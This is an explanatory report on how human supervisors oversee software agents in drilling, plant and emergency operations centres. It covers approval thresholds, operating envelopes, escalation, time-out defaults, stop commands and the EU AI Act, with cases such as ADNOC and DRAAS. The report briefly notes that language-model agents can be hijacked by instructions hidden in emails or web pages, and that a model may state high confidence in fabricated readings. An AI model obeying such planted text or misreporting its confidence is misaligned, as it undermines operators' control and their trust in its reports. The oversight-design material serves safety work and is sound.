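# One human supervisor, several autonomous agents: approval thresholds and escalation in industrial operations centres

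## What the supervisor of an operations centre does

An operations centre is a room, on site or remote, from which staff monitor and direct physical operations such as oil wells, chemical plants or the response to a flood. Machines have done most of the moment-to-moment work for decades. Automatic controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady and software sorts the alarms, while people watch, correct and decide. Software can now make more of the decisions, and vendors sell the newer products as "agents". An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. The supervisor is the person responsible for overseeing one or more agents during a shift. An advisory system can recommend actions, but only a person can carry them out. Many products described as "agentic" are advisory systems.

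### An ordinary shift in three rooms

A drilling rig turns a bit at the end of a long string of steel pipe, while pumps push a heavy fluid, drilling mud, down the pipe and back up around it. The mud carries the cut rock to the surface, and its pressure holds back the oil, gas and water in the surrounding formations. The driller works the pumps and the hoist from a cabin on the rig. A drilling centre, or real-time operations centre in industry terms, receives sensor data from many rigs at once. According to World Oil (2022), one operator's Houston centre supports several directional-drilling jobs (steering the bit along a planned path) in the Permian Basin.

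An engineer on shift at a drilling operations centre reads the overnight summaries, watches trends in torque and pressure, and calls a rig when something looks wrong. Schneider (2026), in *Not just monitoring centers*, describes engineers who follow several active rigs while also writing well programmes, regulatory papers and internal reports. He works for Corva, which sells software to these centres, but his complaint that paperwork competes with monitoring is plausible. Engineers also compare crews. One crew may add a new length of pipe in three minutes where another takes six or nine, and Drilling Contractor's *Remote operations centers earning keep through drilling optimization* describes how a centre finds such gaps and helps plan the correction. Drilling Contractor (2018) reported a procedure for when a rig goes down, in which a major event coordinator finds the people who need to know,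 collects the documents and keeps everyone informed.

In a plant control room the operator sits much closer to the equipment. The control system runs hundreds of small loops, each of which compares a measurement with a target (the set point) and adjusts a valve or a motor. The operator changes set points, answers alarms, and sends a colleague outside to look at a valve that is not working properly. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a hard limit, without needing anyone's approval. When the plant is running well, very little happens. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

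For most of the year, an emergency operations centre may have only a duty officer, who checks forecasts and river gauges. During a flood it fills with people from the fire service, police, hospitals, transport and utilities, working under a manager. Software merges calls, maps and sensor readings, predicts where the water will go, and may propose where to send boats. The people in the room decide who gets scarce equipment and whom to warn, while commanders in the field direct the crews. The centre has little machinery to control, so an agent there would act mostly by sending messages and dispatch orders. An evacuation order is harder to reverse than a change to a machine's set point.

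### One pump and the vocabulary of oversight

Suppose that an agent on a drilling rig calculates that cut rock is piling up in the well, and that the mud pumps should go from 2,000 to 2,300 litres a minute. More flow would lift the rock out. It would also raise the pressure at the bottom of the well, and too much pressure cracks the formation, after which mud drains away into the cracks. (The numbers are invented; the trade-off is real.)

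In a **human-in-the-loop** arrangement, the agent sends its request to the supervisor and waits. The pumps stay at 2,000 until someone approves, so if the supervisor is busy with another rig, the rock keeps piling up.

In a **human-on-the-loop** arrangement, the agent raises the rate by itself. The supervisor sees the change on a screen and can stop or reverse it. If the supervisor is busy with another rig, the higher rate stays in effect even if it is wrong.

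The same agent can work both ways. An **approval threshold** is a preset limit on an action's size, risk, uncertainty or reversibility, beyond which the action needs a person's approval. With a threshold of 100 litres a minute per change, an increase of 50 goes ahead and an increase of 300 needs approval. But a threshold on the size of a change is easy to bypass by accident, since six increases of 50 also reach 2,300 litres a minute without anyone's approval.

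Engineers therefore also need an **operating envelope**, the range of conditions and actions within which an agent may act without asking. For the pump, the envelope might allow 1,900 to 2,150 litres a minute, provided that pressure is below a stated maximum, the bit is drilling and the flow sensors agree with each other. The series of small increases would then stop at 2,150. The agent needs approval to act outside the envelope, and beyond some further limits it should not act even with approval.

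**Escalation** is when an agent hands a decision or problem to a person, or that person hands it to someone with more authority. For example, if less drilling mud comes back than the pumps send down, the agent passes the problem to the supervisor, who calls the drilling superintendent if they suspect cracked rock. Schneider advises drilling centres to settle in advance who owns each alert, who evaluates it, who decides and who escalates.

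Escalation often ends in a takeover, in which a person takes control from the agent. Takeovers go better if staff can hold the operation in a safe state while they work out what to do. Drilling has no universal safe state. Even stopping the pumps is risky, because it lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well and lets the rock settle around the pipe.

### Levels of automation

The best-known attempt to rank the arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control came from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles whose sensors and mechanical arms a person operates from a distance. They were interested in supervisory control, in which a machine acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally steers or reprograms it. Their scale has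 ten levels, which apply to the pump as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person works out the rate and sets it |
| 2 | Lists all the possible rates |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one rate |
| 5 | Recommends one rate and sets it if the person approves |
| 6 | Announces a rate and sets it unless the person vetoes it within a fixed time |
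| 7 | Sets the rate, then informs the person |
| 8 | Sets the rate and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Sets the rate and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Sets the rate and takes no account of the person |

Advisory systems occupy levels 2 to 4. Level 5 is human-in-the-loop, while levels 6 and 7 are human-on-the-loop. Level 6 looks similar to level 5 on a screen, since a request appears and a person may answer it, but at level 6 the action goes ahead if the supervisor does not respond. From level 8 upwards, the supervisor may not learn of the action in time to intervene, so the term "oversight" overstates the supervisor's control.

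A single number, however, does not show which parts of the work are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. For example, a surveillance system might read every sensor on a rig, estimate the risk that the pipe will stick, and recommend a pump rate, which the driller then sets by hand. Its level of automation is high for gathering and analysis, intermediate for deciding, and lowest for acting. In a plant start-up sequence, an operator walks round the equipment, judges that it is ready and presses a button, and the program then opens the valves and starts the pump in the right order. Here the program does all of the acting but leaves the judgement to the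 operator, so it is not useful to ask which of the two systems is "more autonomous".

The division also shows how an approval can mean little. A supervisor with full power over the last function still depends on the machine for the earlier ones. If the screen shows one recommended rate and nothing about the sensor that produced it, the supervisor can refuse the rate but has little basis for doing so. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction from a review of twelve articles on automation in safety-critical work. Transparency lets an operator understand the system, while oversight also requires the authority and the ability to intervene, reverse a faulty decision and adjust the system. The team selected the twelve articles from a larger review by searching for the word "oversight". So small a sample is weak evidence for design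 rules, but the distinction does not depend on the number of articles.

These scales are useful for saying precisely what a system does, but they are a much weaker basis for predicting how a tired operator will handle it on a night shift. In an exchange with fellow researcher Kaber about the evidence for levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. They also wanted research to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

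### Three kinds of agent

Two agents at the same level can differ in how they arrive at an action, which affects what people can check before the agents act. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes executing a policy (a mapping from observations to actions) from generating one, and treats the difference as a continuum from fixed procedures to systems that compose new courses of action while they run. Three kinds of agent along this continuum appear in operations centres.

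Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote. For example, a flow controller holds a pump at its set point, and a safety trip stops the pump at a limit. Some controllers tune their own parameters, but the structure of their control law stays fixed. Engineers can read and test the rules before anyone switches the automation on.

A learned controller gets its policy from data or simulation, often by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well in training. It might choose the pump's set point from the last hour of pressure, torque and flow. It can also behave in ways its designers did not foresee. If training has stopped, the policy no longer changes, so engineers can test it on thousands of simulated wells even though they cannot read it like a rule.

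A language-model agent decides its course of action as it works. Given the goal of cleaning the well, it might read the morning report and the company's procedure, ask for a higher pump rate, schedule a second check, and message the mud engineer. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance, so nobody tested it. In Foster's terms, verification has to shift from the policy to the generator of policies. He adds that these agents, unlike other kinds, can be redirected by a sentence in an email or a web page, because they interpret outside text with the same mechanism they use for their instructions.

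Foster would reserve the word "agent" for systems of this last kind. In the wider sense of software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, all three qualify, and a supervisor may well have all three on one screen. His distinction between capability and authority applies to each. A working connection to the pump drive lets the software change the rate but does not give it permission to do so. The designers of a language-model agent cannot list beforehand what it will try, so its envelope has to sit outside the model, in the permissions and limits of the equipment it can reach.

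### How far plants let agents act in 2026

Conventional automation routinely acts alone in industrial plants, within tasks that engineers have closely defined and with separate safety systems in place.

Learned controllers have far less freedom to act. In the typical published case, the controller handles a single unit or task within conventional limits. In drilling, it is hard to tell from outside how much of a product is learned. Halliburton describes its drilling platform as autonomous, while JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes a system that automates parts of the job and leaves human drillers the tasks that require their expertise. Other learned software monitors operations without controlling them, such as the computer-vision system for spotting an unstable wellbore described in World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance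 technology* (2026).

Language-model agents mostly handle the work around the equipment. TechTarget, a trade publisher, describes industrial agents that help decide what needs attention, which technician should go, which part the job requires and when a person should review a recommendation. It reports that use in production remains limited, and cites a 2026 qualitative study in which companies named verification, outputs that vary from run to run, and missing qualification standards among the obstacles. This evidence is second-hand, and it better supports calling production use uncommon than putting a figure on it.

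The drilling sources also describe AI that advises rather than decides. Schneider wants AI copilots to summarise shifts, classify events and draft reviews without altering decision authority, and since his employer sells such software, he has no obvious reason to understate its role. Rigzone's *ADNOC Deploys AI-Powered Rig Operations Center* describes a centre that covers more than 120 rigs and gives engineers dashboards and early warnings. A start-up's pitch on the website of the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC) advertises an "agentic" architecture and "human-in-the-loop" AI, but its model returns alerts and recommendations, which makes it an advisory system, level 4 at most. Whitfield (2026) reports that three industry speakers at an IADC conference in August 2026 argued that AI and automation were adding to drillers' expertise, not replacing it.

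Nearly all of this information comes from vendors, operators and the trade press. Companies announce their successes but seldom publish the permissions they give their software, so some agents may already act more freely than public sources show.

### Where the disagreement lies

Engineers, operators and researchers disagree about what to do as those permissions widen. Some hold that a person should approve every consequential action before an agent takes it. Others would let agents act alone inside their envelopes while a person watches and steps in only for exceptions. A third group thinks hard limits and independent protective systems must keep the operation safe even when nobody is paying attention, so that safety does not depend on the supervisor at all.

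Much of the dispute is about what human supervisors can and will do. One question is how many agents a person can supervise effectively, a number researchers call fan-out. Another is whether supervisors examine what they approve or develop approval fatigue, the habit of waving requests through after many have proved harmless. A third is whether someone who has watched a quiet screen for six hours can take control of a well in time. People also monitor automation less closely after long reliable service, a decline called automation complacency, so it is unclear how far a good record justifies a supervisor's trust. The right approval thresholds depend on the answers to all these questions and, in an emergency centre, on whether a flood leaves time to ask for approval.

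## The case for human approval before consequential actions

Supporters of prior approval argue first that a machine can do damage before anyone reacts. If an agent sets the mud pump rate too high, a supervisor can lower it within seconds, but that won't repair any rock that has already cracked. They also argue that staff know things about a site that no agent has data on, and that someone must be able to answer for the decision afterwards.

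### Damage, context and responsibility

Fewer commands are reversible than they first appear. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a manual for a platform on which companies build industrial agents, defines a reversible action as one whose effect people can undo without a second operation or a lasting consequence. HiveMQ also asks engineers to consider whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before someone can undo it. A command to a production line is not reversible by this standard, because the line acts on it immediately. Neither is an evacuation order, because people will already be on the road when the correction arrives.

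Ryan Carroll of the oilfield services company SLB made the argument from context at the IADC conference in August 2026, as Whitfield (2026) reported in *AI still requires human expertise to close the loop, says industry panel*. His example was a rotary steerable system, a tool that automatically steers the drill bit towards a target. It will try to hold the line it was given, but "that system doesn't know why", so it cannot recognise when trouble elsewhere in the well has made the target wrong. Carroll added that different companies supply the automated parts of a drilling operation, that their systems have no standard way to exchange information, and that a system running one part can create a risk in another. An engineer who talks to all of those companies may be the only person who understands the whole operation.

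John de Wardt, a drilling consultant on the same panel, was more worried about the data. He cited a 2014 study of six rigs in which about 24% of the drilling data were inaccurate, including torque and the volume of mud in the surface tanks. The study is old and small, and the industry has worked on the problem since, though de Wardt remains sceptical of what that work has achieved. Bad data supports the case for human approval only if the supervisor can check it against another source, for example by phoning the rig. A supervisor who sees only the same wrong tank volume as the agent will probably reach the same wrong conclusion.

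De Wardt was the most direct about responsibility, saying that "the human is accountable for the well and the liability." He also pointed out that a start-up selling an AI application may lack the money and insurance to cover a loss, which would then fall on the companies drilling the well.

The firmest official support for human approval comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because a model can fabricate a plausible but false answer and an operator may act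 on it. By safety they mean protection from physical harm to people and property, so the warning would cover a language-model agent that decides whether to keep pumping while pressure in a well rises.

The agencies are less categorical about other kinds of AI. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". But they also describe small pre-trained models that already run inside local controllers, balancing loads or helping to maintain a known safe state. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies support it with reasoning rather than trials of human approval in working plants.

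Power-plant engineers have been cautious too. An article in POWER Magazine describes AI as "struggling to take hold" in the control layer. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* states that AI in this setting "does not control the process directly". It advises the operators, and the deterministic control system stays in place. Emerson sells such control systems, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the technical point holds. Deterministic control responds to the same inputs in the same way every time. Language models usually don't because, as CISA notes, their engineers build in some randomness. If earlier tests cannot settle what an agent will propose, there is a case for having a person review the proposal itself.

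None of these people wants a person to approve everything. Carroll expects drilling staff to make fewer individual decisions and spend more time choosing how the automated systems should behave, for instance how aggressively they should drill. "There still has to be oversight," he said, but oversight doesn't have to mean approving each action. A company can also assign responsibility without such approvals, by naming an engineer who answers for the limits within which an agent acts alone. Missing context matters less if someone can correct the mistake later. Only the argument from irreversibility depends on approval coming first, which is why supporters speak of consequential actions.

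### How an approval gate works

Suppose the earlier proposal to raise the mud pumps from 2,000 to 2,300 litres a minute comes from a language-model agent that may act only after approval. The agent first has to specify the pump, rate, start time and duration in a form that other software can check. "Increase flow to improve hole cleaning" is too vague, because two supervisors could approve it and mean different things.

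Conventional software, separate from the model, then compares the proposal with the limits. A rate of up to 2,150 is within the operating envelope and goes ahead without a request. At 2,300, the software sends the supervisor a request. Above, say, 2,500, it blocks the action, and even the supervisor cannot approve it. HiveMQ also lets engineers use the model's stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1, to decide whether an action needs stricter treatment. Low confidence is a sensible reason to ask a person, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip the request, since a model may report high confidence in a reading it has fabricated.

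The request should put the action, the reason for it and the likely consequences on one screen. For the pump, it should show the current and proposed rates, the readings that suggest a build-up of rock and when each was taken, the predicted pressure at the bottom of the well, and the pressure at which the rock would crack. The supervisor also needs to know what is likely to happen if they refuse. HiveMQ's sample requests contain much less. The one for stopping a production line gives the name of the quality measure that failed, the agent's confidence and a risk label for each possible answer, but not the measurement itself or the cost of a stop. Another sample begins "I adjusted the threshold", although HiveMQ describes the agent as still waiting for a reply. A busy supervisor could easily think the change had already been made.

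The supervisor can then approve, edit or refuse the request, but first needs some evidence that does not come from the agent. CISA advises companies to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. On a rig, the check might be a call to ask how much rock is coming up with the mud. If the supervisor edits the request to 2,200 for ten minutes, the software has to treat that as a new action and test it against the limits again. HiveMQ's line-stop sample also lets the supervisor delay the stop and send a technician first, which suits the many cases in which the supervisor doesn't yet know whether the stop is needed.

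After approval, the software should read the sensors again, because the well may have changed while the request was waiting. It should then carry out only the action the supervisor approved. CISA recommends logging the AI under an identity separate from any human user's. Otherwise, investigators may be unable to tell whether the driller or the agent changed the rate, which greatly weakens the argument from responsibility.

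A single approval can also cover many actions. According to POWER Magazine, the oil company Aker BP is planning its Yggdrasil development so that three platforms can run without personnel in the process facilities, eventually with a one-button start-up. Whoever presses that button approves a long sequence of automatic actions at once, so they have to judge the whole sequence before it begins.

### When nobody answers

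The supervisor may be on the phone about another rig when an approval request arrives, so designers have to decide beforehand whether the agent should wait, cancel or proceed if there is no reply.

| Default | Request to raise the pump rate | Request to stop a production line |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The rate stays at 2,000 and rock keeps collecting; the request may be out of date when someone approves it | The line runs until someone answers |
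| Cancel | The rate stays at 2,000 and the request closes; the supervisor may never learn of the build-up | The line keeps running and the request closes |
| Proceed | The rate rises to 2,300 although nobody has checked the pressure | The line stops, perhaps on a false alarm |

Waiting for approval and cancelling the action both leave the equipment as it is, which is safe only if its present condition is safe. In HiveMQ's sample configuration for an "emergency" line stop, the platform cancels the stop if nobody replies within ten minutes, and production continues. If the problem is a fault in product quality, the line may produce scrap during those ten minutes and afterwards. If the same setting governed a stop meant to protect people, an unanswered request would leave them in danger, so plants have good reason to leave such stops to their separate safety systems.

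If actions proceed by default when an approval request times out, they go ahead without approval just when the supervisor is busiest. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this default turns level 5 (approval) into level 6 (veto). Engineers can also end up with it without choosing it. On HiveMQ's platform, a new agent requests no approval until someone configures it to. If engineers then require approval but specify no time-out action, the agent proceeds after five minutes. HiveMQ tells them to set the time-out action to rejection for high-impact actions, and to let actions proceed overnight only if they can tolerate an unapproved run.

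No default suits every action, so having a second person on call helps more than refining the time-out rule. HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, and warns that requests pile up if the waiting time is longer than the interval between an agent's runs. For the pump, a sensible design would keep it at its current rate, alert the second person after a minute or two, and discard the proposal once the readings behind it are too old to support a decision.

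### Advice by telephone at DRAAS Command

The purest case of prior approval in drilling is a centre whose software only recommends actions. Whitfield (2026), in *RTOC brings together multiple AI platforms to make data-driven predictions, recommendations*, describes the real-time centre that DRAAS Command, a technology company, opened in The Woodlands, Texas, in March 2025. Its Nvicta AI platform gathers data from each rig and flags problems, such as a risk that the pipe will stick or a crew moving pipe more slowly than planned. A second program, AI SME, suggests what to do. Staff can ask it questions in ordinary language, such as what caused a stuck pipe in a neighbouring well. They then accept or ignore the recommendation, and telephone the rig.

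The company promotes AI SME as agentic software that can carry out multi-step tasks with minimal human intervention. Whitfield also calls it an advisory system, which is a more useful description because people make every change to the well.

The centre's staff work in pods of three, each of which can monitor up to five rigs. A drilling engineer follows the well plan and the software's predictions, a drilling supervisor deals with the rig site, and a directional driller compares the path of the bit with the plan. A bad recommendation therefore has to get past someone in the pod and then someone on the rig, who can see what the crew is doing. A risk of waiting for approval by default is that nothing happens if the pod overlooks a good recommendation.

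When Whitfield reported on the centre in early 2026, two pods, with six people when fully staffed, were following a total of two land rigs. DRAAS was in talks to add two more. The centre was therefore operating far below its stated capacity of five rigs per pod. Whitfield gives no figures on how often staff rejected a recommendation or whether they were right to. The arrangement evidently works with plenty of people, but the centre has not yet tested it with one person watching many agents.

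### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law requires less than DRAAS practises. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, set out in full in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The extent of these measures depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

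These provisions do not require approval before each action, so a system that acts alone while a person watches could comply. The legislators did require prior approval for one use, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. The legislators chose not to require prior approval for operating valves and pumps.

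The duties do not yet apply to critical infrastructure. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the duties were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For safety components of products under EU safety legislation, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

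Even then, many systems in operations centres will fall outside these rules. The infrastructure category covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name oil drilling. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald summarises them, the operator must also be a designated "critical entity" and the AI must be a safety component, which directly protects the infrastructure. The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so software that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count, provided that its failure creates no risk to health or safety.

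Only some advisory systems count as high-risk. In the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, though an operator might struggle to tell it from the first.

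### Whether the person is paying attention

Critics of prior approval answer that its value depends on how attentively the supervisor reviews proposals. Suppose one proposal in a thousand would cause serious harm. Over ten thousand proposals, a supervisor who catches nine in ten of the harmful ones lets one through, while a supervisor who catches one in ten lets nine through. Catching only one in ten is hardly better than requiring no approval, yet managers may believe that they have a safeguard. One critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". He adds that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

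Warning supervisors about automation bias is a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how system design and context of use cause over-reliance. A supervisor who understands automation bias can still approve a bad request at four in the morning, because nothing on the screen gives grounds for doubt and the last two hundred requests were fine. This kind of approval fatigue is the main practical threat to human approval as a safeguard.

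Supporters accept the danger and reply that companies should ask for approval less often and give the supervisor more support. HiveMQ recommends requesting approval only when the situation warrants it, since constant requests reduce the attention each one gets. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills, and proposes training, clear procedures and explainable outputs. It adds that keeping people in the loop gives them practice making decisions, which better prepares them for an emergency. De Wardt wants companies to ask who verified the input data, whether the output is logical and what risks it creates. Approval is a substantive check when the supervisor has the time and knowledge to answer those questions.

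This reply is convincing for actions that are rare, slow and hard to undo, where the supervisor has ten minutes and a telephone. It is much weaker for requests that arrive every few minutes. It also creates a problem for the view it defends, because if companies protect the supervisor's attention by cutting the number of requests, the agents take all other actions without approval, and someone still has to monitor those actions.

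## The case for a supervisor who intervenes by exception

Advocates of intervention by exception want the supervisor's main job to be monitoring. Plants have long used this human-on-the-loop arrangement for conventional automation, and advocates want to extend it to decisions that people still make, such as how fast to drill or when to raise the pump rate.

### Speed, consistency and scarce expertise

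An automated controller can compare the pressure in a well with its limit many times a minute. If a supervisor has to approve an action and takes five minutes to answer, the readings behind the request are five minutes old by then. The controller also applies the same limit at any hour, whereas drilling crews differ widely even at routine jobs such as adding a length of pipe.

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, has criticised automated drilling in recent years but accepts part of this argument. In *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026), it acknowledges that such systems can make operations more consistent and analyse more information, faster and in more detail.

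Part of the argument from expertise is that a supervisor doesn't have time to approve every action. If an agent makes 200 small adjustments in a twelve-hour shift and each takes thirty seconds to approve carefully, the supervisor spends 100 minutes on that agent. Eight such agents would take more than thirteen hours, which is longer than the shift. Some companies already have more readings to monitor than people could check unaided. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) reports that the Norwegian oil company Equinor uses AI to follow more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors. Engineers have to rely on software to point out the unusual readings.

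Satyam Priyadarshy, a former Halliburton technology fellow who now runs a consultancy, goes furthest, arguing in a guest editorial, JPT's *The Agentic Oil Field*, that waiting for manual intervention costs money. He says production could rise by up to 8% if agents adjust equipment themselves, but by less than 4% if software only informs people. He attributes these figures to his own research but gives no method or field data, and he sells advice on making the change. It is reasonable to expect delay to cost some money, but the 8% figure is a forecast.

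### From the envelope to the stop command

The pump in the earlier example had a fixed envelope of 1,900 to 2,150 litres a minute. Some drilling systems recalculate theirs as the well changes. *Drilling automation can now integrate predictive intelligence for faster decision making* (Welmer, 2026) describes how this works. Welmer is chief technology officer of Sekal, a Norwegian company that sells such a system.

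In his account, a lower layer of software keeps each machine within its mechanical limits. The drilling control system above it updates the limits for the well using physical models of fluid flow, temperature and mechanical forces, and the driller can set limits too. If a value crosses a threshold, a safeguard acts automatically before the value reaches a level that would damage the well. The models are physical equations written by engineers, so this part of the system is conventional, though elaborate, automation.

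A moving envelope lets a crew work closer to the limit. When crews pull pipe out of a well or lower it in, moving it too fast can upset the pressure. On a long well in Norway's Troll field, the software updated the speed limit continuously and the crew worked at 96% of it, averaging 830 metres an hour, which Welmer calls a record. A driller who had to estimate the limit by hand would have good reason to go slower. But working at 96% leaves little room for error in the model that calculates the limit. Engineers can reduce that risk by setting fixed outer limits that the model cannot change.

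Welmer also notes that wells tolerate occasional pressure peaks but deteriorate when the peaks recur. An envelope should therefore limit how often the agent approaches the edge as well as how far it goes.

Near the edge, the supervisor needs warning. The pump example could work as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Proposed rate (litres a minute) | What the software does | What the supervisor can do |
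|---|---|---|
| 1,900 to 2,100 | The agent changes the rate and reports it afterwards | Reverse the change |
| Above 2,100, up to 2,150 | The agent announces the change, waits 60 seconds, then makes it | Veto the change before it happens |
| Above 2,150, up to 2,500 | The agent leaves the rate alone and escalates | Approve, edit or refuse the change, or take control |
| Above 2,500 | Separate software blocks the change | Call in the people who set the limit |

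The first two rows correspond to levels 7 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If an agent reports only after acting, the supervisor can only undo the action. That is acceptable for a small change to a pump but useless for a warning already sent to residents. An agent that acts unless vetoed gives the supervisor a chance to prevent the action.

The supervisor has a real chance to veto an action only if they can notice the message, understand it and answer within the veto period. If other work takes the supervisor away from the screen for twenty minutes of every hour, in stretches much longer than 60 seconds, about a third of the notices will expire unread. For those actions, the veto period achieves no more than a report afterwards would. A log of whether anyone opened each notice would at least let managers see how often this happens. Lengthening the veto period helps only if the action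 on the well can be delayed that long.

An escalation requires more of the supervisor than a notice does, because the agent will not act until someone decides. The message needs to include everything in an approval request, plus what the agent has already tried and how soon the problem will get worse if nobody responds. The agent should also escalate when it can no longer rely on its inputs, for instance when two flow sensors give conflicting readings, even if the proposed rate is well inside the envelope.

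Finally, the supervisor needs a stop command, and everyone has to know what it stops. On a rig, where stopping the mud pumps can be dangerous, the command should withdraw the agent's permission to give orders and leave the pumps running at their current rate under their ordinary controller. A second command should bring the equipment to a safe state. Both should work through a channel the agent does not control, since the agent may have failed when the supervisor needs them.

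Supervision gets harder when several agents share a well. Welmer points out that their aims can conflict, because drilling faster produces more cut rock for the mud to clear. Sekal and Halliburton reconcile such aims with a coordinating program they call an orchestrator. If a supervisor stops the agent that keeps the hole clean, the orchestrator has to slow the drilling as well.

### Who watches which agent

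The simplest way to divide the work is by site, with one supervisor responsible for every agent on a rig or platform. That person knows the history of the operation and can see when two agents' actions conflict. However, the workload can be uneven, since one supervisor may have three problems while a colleague has none.

Companies can also divide the work by function, so that one specialist follows pressure on all the rigs and another follows the path of the bit. This spreads rare expertise further, but a problem that involves both pressure and steering may have no obvious owner. The DRAAS centre in Texas combines the two by giving each pod of specialists its own group of rigs. In a shared pool, whoever is free takes the next escalation from any site. This wastes the least staff time, but the person who takes the problem may know nothing about the well until the message arrives.

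Merging control rooms changes the load on each person. Offshore's *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management* reports that the Yggdrasil area in the North Sea needed one onshore control room instead of two because one company was put in charge of the whole area. At Johan Sverdrup, a large Equinor field, a new processing platform was added to an existing control room. Havtil's *Equinor Johan Sverdrup control room* (2026) describes an audit intended partly to assess the extra strain on the operators. The number of agents one person can supervise, called the fan-out, depends on this kind of load as well as on the software.

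If the second person on call is busy too, the escalation should pass to the shift leader. Someone has to accept the escalation explicitly, because otherwise two people may send the rig contradictory instructions, or each may assume the other is dealing with it.

A storm or a failed data link can cause trouble on many rigs at once, which limits how much a second supervisor helps. Two supervisors who are each busy 30% of the time would both be busy 9% of the time if their workloads were independent, but events that occupy both of them make the true figure higher. Companies that plan staffing from ordinary days will underestimate how often nobody is free to handle an escalation.

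Dividing authority between rig and shore causes problems even without advanced agents. Gulf Oil and Gas' *Equinor* (2024) reprints a notice from the regulator Havtil about Statfjord B, an Equinor platform whose offshore drilling staff work with colleagues on land. Havtil found breaches of its rules in four areas, including responsibilities and authorities, and the information and arrangements for monitoring and control between platform and shore. If the centre does not answer, a driller on a staffed rig can still act, but a platform with nobody aboard needs an automatic response.

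### ADNOC's centre for more than 120 rigs

The largest published claim for what one engineer can oversee comes from the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC). In August 2026 it announced that its AI-enabled operations centre, which uses software from SLB, now covered its fleet of more than 120 onshore and offshore rigs. According to SLB (2026), ADNOC reports that engineering effort falls by 30% to 40% and that engineers can support two to three times more rigs "while maintaining effective oversight". *ADNOC, AGR advance AI applications for drilling and well operations*, an article in the trade magazine Offshore, presents the second result as a claim.

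The two figures are difficult to reconcile. An engineer who spends 30% to 40% less effort on each rig can cover about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many in the same hours. Doubling the number of rigs would require 50% less effort on each, and tripling it would require 67% less. The figures may refer to different parts of the job, but ADNOC does not say in the announcement how it arrived at either, how many rigs each engineer supported before, or how it judged that oversight remained effective.

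According to a caption in The National's *The race to digitise UAE's upstream oil and gas* (2021), ADNOC's earlier centre could already monitor up to 120 rig sites at once, so the size of the fleet is not evidence that the new software has made a difference. Any difference would be in how many engineers the work takes and how much they notice, and ADNOC has not published data on either.

According to SLB, analyses that took a day now take minutes, and reports that took days take hours. ADNOC also says that the centre can shorten the response to incidents by 4 to 12 hours. Those responses must have taken more than four hours before, so the figure must come from problems that develop slowly. It is little evidence of how much the centre helps with a sudden pressure change that a crew must deal with in minutes.

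As announced, the centre is an advisory system. It monitors, analyses and reports, and the announcement mentions no software that controls a rig. The centre's results therefore do not show that one engineer can supervise two or three times as many autonomous agents. ADNOC does want to go further, and Rigzone notes that in November 2025 the company announced an agreement with Microsoft to develop AI agents for autonomous operations.

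### Equinor's automated well and Aker BP's plans for Yggdrasil

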